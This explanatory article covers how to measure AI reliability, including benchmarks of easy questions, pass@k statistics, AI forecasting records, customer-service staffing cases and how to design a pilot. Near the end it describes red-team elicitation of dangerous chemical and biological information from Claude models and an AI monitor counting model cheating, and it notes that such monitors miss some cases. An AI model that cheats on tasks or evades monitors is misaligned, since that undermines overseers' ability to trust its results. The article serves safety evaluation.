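Estimating the model's reliability from its ten solutions requires knowing how many problems OpenAI tried, and that number is missing. If OpenAI tried 100, the success rate was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 18%. If it tried only 12, the rate was 83%, with an interval from about 52% to 98%.

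Either rate would apply only to problems like these, where, according to OpenAI, mathematicians had made no progress on the main question for at least ten years. The same model might solve nearly every problem in a university course. If it failed on 90 of 100 open problems, concluding that it gets 90% of mathematics wrong would be as large a mistake as seeing only the ten solutions and expecting it to solve the next open problem.

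Even a 10% success rate can be very useful if someone can easily tell which answers are right. OpenAI had its model write each of the ten arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A mathematician can rely on a proof that passes this check without knowing how often the model fails.

A count of attempts would still not show what the model does when it fails. It might report that it is stuck, or it might produce a convincing but wrong proof. If it reports when it is stuck, a user without a proof checker could trust most of the answers it offers. If it produces a wrong proof each time it fails, nine out of ten answers would be wrong at a 10% success rate.

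A fixed list of problems makes the failures easier to see. Epoch AI has its own collection of unsolved problems. It gives each model it tests four attempts at every problem and publishes which problems AI has solved. Readers can count the unsolved problems as well as the solved ones, and a company can't improve the result by leaving out the problems its model failed.

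## What failures on easy questions show

In November 2026, Google researchers published a fixed list of questions that people find easy but AI models had got wrong, whereas Epoch AI's unsolved problems are hard for everyone. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 544 such questions to 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

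### How the researchers chose the questions

The researchers began with popular posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They used these posts and a 500-question pilot to identify 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each.

A question qualified only if it was easy to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. The models ranged from the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

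The final exam has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, at least three out of four human raters had answered each original question correctly. The researchers published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them.

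This is a selected sample, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Some questions probably got in by chance. If all five models had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly each time, there would still be a 33% chance that at least one of their 20 answers was wrong.

### What the 18 models scored

The models had no web search, code or special instructions. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. Under a stricter measure, a model passed a family only if it answered each of the family's four questions correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in all. The five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

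OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 80.5% of families, the lowest of the five. The weakest of the 18 models passed only 18.6%, so someone who tries a cheap, fast model may badly misjudge what the leading ones can do.

Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that these included mistakes about position, direction or a path (31% of wrong answers) and mistakes in counting objects (23%). Only 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so the models must have been wrong on those about twice as often as on the text questions, or more. People who only type text to a chatbot will probably see fewer of these failures than the overall scores suggest.

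### Whether ordinary benchmarks hide the failures

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the most it can do, and hide its floor, what it can do every time. This is true of tests that give a model several tries and count its best one. A single-try score, however, counts every failure, so it isn't a ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% reflects the 2.2% of answers it got wrong, but it doesn't show how those wrong answers are spread over the questions.

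Astra's mistakes are clustered. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families, but it actually does so in 92.4%. Its error rate works out to an average of 0.35 mistakes per family. Since only 7.6% of families contain any mistakes, those families must average 0.35/0.076, or nearly five. Astra therefore has a few weak spots where it often fails, and is very dependable elsewhere. Trying a few variants of a question is a good way to find such weak spots.

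Some of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row, which would lower people's scores too. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best five models. If the raters' mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes are probably bunched too, and many may be slips that a second look would correct, but without testing people on repeated attempts, we can't tell whether they are more consistent than the best models.

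The argument about floors is stronger for comparing models. The top five models scored within about two points of one another on a single try, but their scores for families passed were spread over 12 points. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using variations on school mathematics problems, that three smaller models with indistinguishable scores on standard tests could have substantially different failure rates. A model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999% of the time look the same on most tests, yet the first fails a hundred times as often.

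*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposed a stricter use of easy questions: correcting the errors in existing benchmarks, ordering the benchmarks by difficulty and finding the hardest one on which a model scores 100%. This shows roughly where a model stops being dependable. But by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

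Consistency on easy questions is a poor guide to performance on professional work. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families of easy questions, far fewer than Astra, but scored 17 points higher than Astra on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two tests measure different things, and Epoch's has only 11 tasks. Still, a manager who rejected Fable 5.2 because it miscounted mugs might have chosen the worse model for writing research reports.

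### Success at least once and success every time

Let *p* be the chance that a system succeeds on one try, and suppose tries don't affect one another. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@*k*. The chance of success in all *k* tries is *p*ᵏ, which they write as pass^*k*.

| Success rate on one try | At least one success in 4 | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 4 | Success in all 20 |
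|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 88% | 0.01% | nearly 0% |
| 50% | 94% | nearly 100% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 99.99% | nearly 100% | 66% | 12% |
| 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 89% | 54% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 96% | 82% |

A brief test can easily miss a capability. If a system can do a task 10% of the time, a single try will fail 90% of the time, and 20 tries will all fail 12% of the time. A brief test can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. A system that gets 97% of steps right looks excellent in a short trial, but it will finish only 54% of jobs that require 20 correct steps in a row. To finish 95% of them, it would need to get 99.7% of steps right.

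The chance of at least one success matters to people who can easily recognise a right answer and discard the rest, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. It also matters to anyone assessing whether a system could help with something dangerous, since a person with bad intentions can keep trying. The chance of success every time matters to an organisation that wants a system to do a task unattended, such as paying invoices. If a person checks each result and can redo the bad ones, the average success rate is usually more useful than either.

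These formulas can be badly wrong if some tasks are harder for the system than others. Suppose a system solves 10% of problems every time and the other 90% never. Its success rate is 10%, but giving it 20 tries at each problem is no better than giving it one. Similarly, a system that always gets the same 97% of questions right and always fails the rest will pass 97% of them however many times the test is repeated. For a given average success rate, differences between tasks always make at least one success less likely, and success on every try more likely, than the formulas predict. This is why Astra passed more families than you would expect from its single-try score.

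Steps within a job can also depend on one another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a number of future tasks, but notes that this definition doesn't cover agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. But an agent may also notice and repair its mistakes, and so could finish far more than 54% of 20-step jobs. Finding out how many it finishes requires testing it on whole jobs.

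### How the setup changes what a short test finds

A system's success rate also depends on how someone asks and what tools it has. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Repeated tries with the wrong setup are a slow way to discover what a model can do. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success at a task with a plain prompt, and a 60% chance with a good prompt and the right tools. Three tries with the plain prompt will all fail 73% of the time, while three with the better setup will all fail only 6% of the time.

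Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a large measured difference of this kind from September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works with any company's model and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

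The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do, while the lower one is a fairer basis for comparing it with rivals in the same harness. A customer's results may not match either score. If OpenAI tuned its harness to this sort of game, the gain may not carry over to office work, and a customer whose setup is worse than both harnesses could get an even lower score.

On Humanity's First Exam, reasoning effort, the amount of computing a model uses before it answers, helped much more with text and symbols than with images. A person who tries a chatbot in its fastest mode may therefore underestimate how well it can solve a logic puzzle, but be about right that it can't count the mugs in an image.

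The exam allowed no tools, which makes sense for measuring the model alone. But many people now use chatbots that can search the web and run code, and code could enlarge part of an image or do a calculation. A failure on the exam doesn't prove that these chatbots would fail too.

### Mistakes that go out of date

In 2024 many people shared examples of chatbots answering that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which often span several letters, so its input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Later models learned to spell the word out before counting, and leading ones now rarely make the mistake. People who remember it may still think that chatbots can't count letters.

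Tests made from failures go out of date in the same way. Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge whose name the Google researchers borrowed, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Largely because of this selection, chatbots that scored above 90% on other popular tests did very badly when the exam came out in early 2025. Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

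Humanity's First Exam shows how quickly this can happen. At least one of five models had failed each original question in May or June 2026, and by November the best five models got nearly all of them right. These scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because a single wrong answer from the weakest of the earlier models was enough for a question to be included, so the leading models of June might already have done well on many of them. The researchers plan to keep the exam current, and Google is running a public competition until 15 December to find everyday questions that the latest models still get wrong.

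A correct answer to a famous question is weak evidence that a model has overcome the weakness the question exposed, since the question and its answer are now widely available online. Asking about several unusual words is a better test of whether a chatbot can count letters than asking about "strawberry". The variants in the Google exam also help detect memorized answers, because a model that has learned only one answer will fail when the objects or layout change.

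### Forecasts that expected too little

If people keep judging AI by its old failures, they should tend to underestimate it, and forecasts of its progress have mostly been too low. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

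| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
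| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's and still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

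Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much companies would earn from it, but not how fast it would change the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Some other forecasts overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, predicted unusually fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by August came true, and the failures include a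 claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of the loudest ones will contain many that are too high. Todd's surveys are better evidence of what most people expected.

The forecasts Todd scored are less independent than they look because they all cover the same 18-month period. Faster progress than expected would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. The record is therefore strong evidence that people underestimated progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they always will.

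### How much old impressions can explain

Todd did not test why the forecasts were too low. Outdated impressions could be part of the reason, since the public made larger errors than AI experts and probably has less recent experience with leading models. But superforecasters may have been cautious because dramatic predictions usually fail, and company leaders have access to unreleased models and commercial reasons to be optimistic. These explanations fit the ranking of the groups just as well.

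Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes, and neither involves old impressions. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear that this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old pace and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On the steady trend Todd describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

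The timing of the FrontierMath forecasts supports this account. Someone whose picture of AI is six months old but who expects the right pace of progress will make every forecast about six months late, while someone who expects too slow a pace will be later the further ahead they look. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, so the first forecast was at least a year late. It reached 94% in September 2026, so the second was more than three years late, or nearly three if the last few points take a while. The growing delay suggests that the main error was expecting too slow a pace.

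That is one well-informed forecaster on one benchmark, and old impressions may matter more for people who rarely use AI. But the mathematics survey suggests that old impressions don't fully explain the errors, even among experts. Researchers who had published at leading AI conferences presumably knew what the models of 2024 could do, and they were still wrong by almost 30 years. To measure the effect of old impressions, researchers could ask people what current models can do, correct the mistakes of a randomly chosen half, and then compare the two halves' forecasts.

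## Replacing staff after a promising pilot

A company with good early results from AI can easily expect too much of it, even though forecasters have mostly expected too little. The mistake is hard to undo once people have left, because hiring and training replacements takes months. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both planned for fewer customer service staff after introducing AI. Both partly reversed their plans in 2025, though neither gave up on AI.

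### Klarna's first month

In February 2024 Klarna published results from the first month of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats, two-thirds of the company's total, and Klarna estimated that it did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents. They also made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and settled their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

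Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the total, so sampling error is tiny. But people still handled the other third, and those chats were probably harder. Suppose human agents resolve 98% of easy chats and 80% of hard ones, and two-thirds of all chats are easy. Before the company introduces AI, its agents resolve 92% overall. An assistant that takes only the easy chats and resolves 95% of them looks better than the agents, even though they resolved 98% of such chats. Klarna's comparisons of satisfaction, repeat inquiries and speed could all make the assistant look better in the same way.

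Other figures suggest that people kept the harder work. Big Technology reports that the assistant at first couldn't tell customers why Klarna had refused them certain services. After it gained this ability, Klarna estimated that it was doing the work of about 800 agents, 100 more than before. Yet in May 2025 Klarna was still outsourcing work to what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called "the few thousand human agents", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If that means 2,000 to 3,000 people, the assistant was handling two-thirds of the chats but doing only 21% to 29% of the combined work. The comparison is rough because the agents may also have answered phone calls and emails.

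Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said this approach no longer suited the company, and that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025)). Klarna began testing a service in which freelance agents work from home, and promised that customers could always reach a person.

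Klarna meant the freelancers to replace outsourced agents, although some reports describe the company as rehiring people it had replaced with chatbots. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these freelancers, the company was still not replacing employees who left. Gizmodo reported that Siemiatkowski had earlier called its workforce cuts "natural attrition" rather than layoffs.

Siemiatkowski's remarks are good evidence that Klarna had cut spending on customer service too far, but they don't show how much of the problem came from the AI. Klarna reported after the first month, and again in 2025, that customers rated the assistant and human agents equally. An average rating can hide serious failures. If 2% of customers have a complicated dispute and the assistant handles every dispute badly, the other 98% can keep the average high.

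Klarna was still expanding its use of AI in late 2026. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) announced a personal assistant that shops, arranges returns and makes bookings through WhatsApp and iMessage. The assistant opened with a waiting list in November, so it is too new to count as a success.

### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank introduced a "voice bot" to find out what callers needed and pass them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. ITPro reports that at the end of July the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank had at most two months of results by then.

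Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because it thought the bank had not been open enough about call volumes (Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*). In August the bank dropped the cuts and apologised. Staff could keep their jobs, move to another role or take a redundancy payment.

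The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 jobs were not redundant after all. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. The bot might have handled 2,000 calls a week that would otherwise have reached staff, while customers made 5,000 more calls for other reasons. Staff would then have been busier than before even though the bot worked as the bank described. In that case, the bank's mistake would have been its forecast of demand rather than its opinion of the AI.

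A reduction of this size would also be very hard to detect by comparing call totals. Microsoft, which helped build the bank's customer-service system, says the contact centre gets 50,000 phone calls a day, or 350,000 in a seven-day week. A drop of 2,000 is less than 1% of that. If weekly totals normally vary by about 3%, the difference between a four-week average before the launch and one after it has a standard error of roughly 7,400 calls, nearly four times the claimed reduction.

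The 2,000 avoided calls a week also seem too few to occupy 45 people. At 38 hours each, they work 1,710 hours a week, so every avoided call would have to save 51 minutes of paid time. But the bot could have saved time in other ways. Cutting 18 seconds from each of the 350,000 calls would save about as many hours. A manager deciding how many people to keep would need to measure the time saved directly, and the bank's public figure covers only the number of calls.

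Another reason the reversal is weak evidence about the bot's quality is that the bank might have backed down even if its figures had been sound. It faced a public dispute and another tribunal hearing on 25 August over only 45 jobs. The union wanted to show that AI could not replace its members, while the bank had reason to blame its own planning instead of a technology it was promoting. Neither has published call records that would settle the question.

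### An AI service the bank extended

The Commonwealth Bank's text-based service is a more favourable example. In November 2024 the bank launched a generative AI chatbot, after moving nearly 700 topics from older chatbots to a new system. The system answers simple questions, follows fixed steps for regulated matters such as fraud disputes, and passes sensitive conversations to a person with a summary.

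Microsoft reports that in May 2026 the messaging service resolved about 84.6% of self-service conversations without the customer needing another channel. By July the bank was planning to use the system outside its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. By then the bank had used the system for well over a year, much longer than it had used the voice bot when it announced the job cuts.

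This is a supplier's account of its own product, and the figure may overstate how well the product works. Customers who choose self-service probably have simpler problems than those who phone. A conversation can also look resolved because the customer gave up. The bank could check by counting how many of these customers called or wrote again about the same problem within a week. Its decision to expand the service suggests that managers are satisfied, but managers can misjudge a system when they expand it, just as they can when they cut staff.

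The bank has also kept cutting jobs. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year, many of them in technology, while the bank said that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026)). These totals don't show how many people AI has replaced. The union also accused the bank of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. In November a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks to answer questions about AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

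### What managers and workers report

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank had at least some results when they made their plans. Other executives may cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later. A few months before he talked about lower quality, Siemiatkowski went well beyond Klarna's customer-service results by saying that AI could already do every job people do.

Surveys do not yet show how common this is. An executive who says AI made a job unnecessary may be describing work the AI already does, a forecast, or a cost cut that would have happened anyway. A useful survey would ask both executives and the people who had been doing the work whether the AI was doing it on the day the company announced the cut.

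The available surveys suggest disappointment among both managers and workers. The research firm Gartner found that fewer than 30% of AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the return on AI, after companies had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024 (American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). This measure is second-hand, since the AI leaders were reporting or guessing what their bosses thought.

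*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites two surveys of workers. In a 2026 WalkMe report, 54% had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. In a 2025 GoTo survey, 62% of employees thought AI was significantly overhyped, but 86% said they were not using AI tools to their full potential.

These percentages come from different questions put to different people, so subtracting one from another does not give the gap between managers and workers. Qi and Wang give no sample sizes or response rates for the worker surveys. WalkMe and GoTo both sell workplace software, so they may benefit from a finding that employees need help with their tools. A proper comparison would need answers from managers and workers at the same firm about the same tool. Even then, the workers' answers would not measure the tool's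 effect, since developers in METR's trial were badly wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

Qi and Wang also present a mathematical model of misjudging a tool at work. A worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI leads to more successful work. If the worker overestimates it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI can make them cut back so far that the amount of successful work falls. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

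In Qi and Wang's model, a firm can lose money on a better system if its staff stop checking at the wrong time. In the model, workers who underestimate AI can also sometimes raise the firm's profit, because their extra care offsets other incentives to rush. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Qi and Wang did not test them on a firm.

### From 50 tickets to 100,000

Most companies can't start with 2.3 million conversations. Suppose a firm tries an AI system on 50 support tickets and it resolves 47 of them. The observed failure rate is 6%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 16.5%. At 100,000 tickets a month, the firm could see anywhere from about 1,300 to 16,500 failures.

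The difference affects how many staff are needed. If each failure takes 15 minutes to fix, one person working 150 hours a month can handle 600 failures. The table shows how a larger pilot with the same 6% failure rate would narrow the range.

| Failures in the pilot | 95% interval for the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 tickets | Full-time staff needed to fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 1.3% to 16.5% | 1,300 to 16,500 | 2 to 28 |
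| 15 of 250 | 3.4% to 9.7% | 3,400 to 9,700 | 6 to 16 |
| 60 of 1,000 | 4.6% to 7.7% | 4,600 to 7,700 | 8 to 13 |

A manager who plans for the observed 6% would keep ten people for this work. After the smallest pilot, ten could be far too many or far too few. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If customers have to report failures, some will leave instead, which reduces the staff's work but loses the firm business.

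All of these intervals assume that the tickets are a random sample of the firm's work, which they seldom are in a pilot. Managers have good reasons to begin with easy cases. Common questions such as "Where is my refund?" already have written answers, a mistake does little harm, and the firm can set up the system quickly. Suppliers also want a successful demonstration. If the system passes difficult tickets to people and the firm counts only the tickets the system handled, the sample becomes easier still.

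Piloting AI on easy cases is sensible if the firm then uses it only for those cases. It is risky if the firm applies the pilot's result to harder cases too, as the manager in Dreyfuss and Raux's all-or-nothing model does. Staff may also find their work harder once AI handles the simple tickets, because more of what remains is disputes and angry customers. If the firm expects them to close as many tickets an hour as before, it will have too few people.

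### A sounder pilot

A better pilot starts with tickets drawn at random from everything the firm received over a period long enough to include busy weeks. The firm should include tickets that the AI would normally pass to a person, and record those transfers separately from right and wrong answers. A transfer is usually much less harmful than a wrong answer, but it still takes someone's time.

The firm also needs to decide what counts as a success, and how many successes are enough, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a manager who hoped for 95% and got 91% may decide that 90% was the real requirement. Suppose the firm needs to know that the system is better than 90%, and wants an 80% chance of finding this out if its true success rate is 95%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of tickets is

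*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 238.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the difference the firm wants to detect. With 240 tickets, the system would need to resolve at least 226. A system with a true success rate of 90% would do this less than 2% of the time, while one at 95% would do it about 78% of the time. With only 50 tickets, even 49 successes would narrowly fail the same test.

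A system can pass an overall mark and still have a serious weakness. If 90% of tickets are routine and the other 10% are disputes, a system that resolves 97% of the routine tickets but only 60% of the disputes still resolves 93.3% of all tickets. The firm should report results for each kind of ticket separately. A random sample of 240 tickets would contain only about 24 disputes, so the firm may want to test extra disputes and then weight the results to match the real workload. If the system fails the test on disputes, the firm can leave those to people and use AI for the rest.

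Current staff should handle the same tickets as the AI, because a target of resolving 95% of tickets may be too strict if experienced agents resolve 88%, or too lenient if they resolve 99%. One way to do this is to have the AI write an answer to each incoming ticket without sending it, while staff deal with the customer as usual. This also protects customers during the pilot. It works less well for long conversations, because the customer's next message depends on the answer they received.

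If staff and the AI handle separate random samples of tickets, distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 90% one takes about 435 tickets each, or 870 in total. Giving both the same tickets usually reduces that number, because both then face the same hard ones. The size of the reduction depends on how often they fail on the same tickets.

Graders should judge the answers without knowing which came from the AI, though they may still recognise its style. BCG's graders also gave high marks to well-written notes that recommended the wrong brand. It is safer to check each answer against the customer's account and the firm's rules, and then see whether the customer comes back with the same problem. Two people should grade some of the same tickets, because a five-point difference means little if the graders disagree about one ticket in ten.

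Even a fair test of a bot's answers won't show how many staff a firm can spare. The Commonwealth Bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to staff and the rest to its voice bot, then compared the staff time used per caller in each group. A seasonal rise in calls would have affected both groups equally, so it would not have hidden or exaggerated the bot's effect. The bank would still have needed a separate forecast of call numbers.

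A firm can also limit the cost of being wrong by waiting before it cuts jobs. When the bank put the 45 jobs under review, it had about 220 vacancies in frontline retail roles. It could have moved some of the staff into those roles and brought them back if needed. This costs more than immediate redundancies if the AI works well, but less than rebuilding a team if it doesn't.

The firm should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the firm changes the prompts or the information the system can use. Rerunning the old tickets shows whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The firm also needs new tickets, because it may have adjusted the system to pass the old ones, and because customers' questions change when it introduces a product or raises a fee.

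## Clean safety tests and rare failures

A firm can use a pilot of 240 tickets to estimate how often a support bot fails at ordinary work, but not to rule out a rare, serious failure, such as revealing one customer's details to another. AI developers have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day.

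### What a test without failures can rule out

By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean trials.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
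|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

A clean test of this size is strong evidence against a failure that happens once in 100 uses, but almost no evidence against one that happens once in 100,000. That is probably good enough when the failure is a clumsy reply, but even one failure in a million uses could be too many when the failure is giving instructions that help someone make a weapon.

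These figures also assume that the testers would notice every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to count cheating for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 1,000 clean trials provide as much evidence as 500 trials in which every failure would be caught, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.6%.

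### Forecasting failures the test did not produce

Few developers can run three million trials for every kind of harm. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information from a small test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still produce a harmful one on another try. Their method measures how close each query comes to causing a failure:

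1. For each test query, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.
2. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. They plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line at the top end.
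4. They fit the line and extend it to queries too rare to have appeared in the test.

If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the straight line means that −ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*^(−*k*), where *C* and *k* come from the fit, so every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. As the queries become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

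| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If all queries follow this pattern, a test that takes one answer from each of 1,000 queries will find no failures about 99.9% of the time. A million queries will produce at least one failure more than 70% of the time. Someone could predict this from the elicitation probabilities, but not from the number of failures in the test.

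### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to get older Claude models to reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 queries for each topic, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers went from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the forecasts in the other 28% of cases must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. In most of these cases, both the forecast and the true value were tiny probabilities, so the error would often make little practical difference.

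A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The researchers also forecast the chance that a model would give a particular harmful answer at least once during a whole deployment. Their forecasts, made from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were typically off by a factor of about 20. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which risks to investigate first, but not to certify that a risk is below 1%.

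In a smaller and more realistic experiment, researchers sampled answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The largest deployments in these experiments had at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and the researchers could not check forecasts for billions of queries. They also fit each line to only ten queries, so a different random test could give quite a different forecast.

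The most important assumption is that deployment queries resemble test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, but real users find new uses for a model, and people trying to misuse it change their queries when the first ones fail. The method can also miss a failure whose trigger doesn't appear in the test. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice only when someone writes a dose in an unusual unit, which happens once in 50,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no such case, and the ten highest scores would come from unrelated queries.

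### When the test looks like a test

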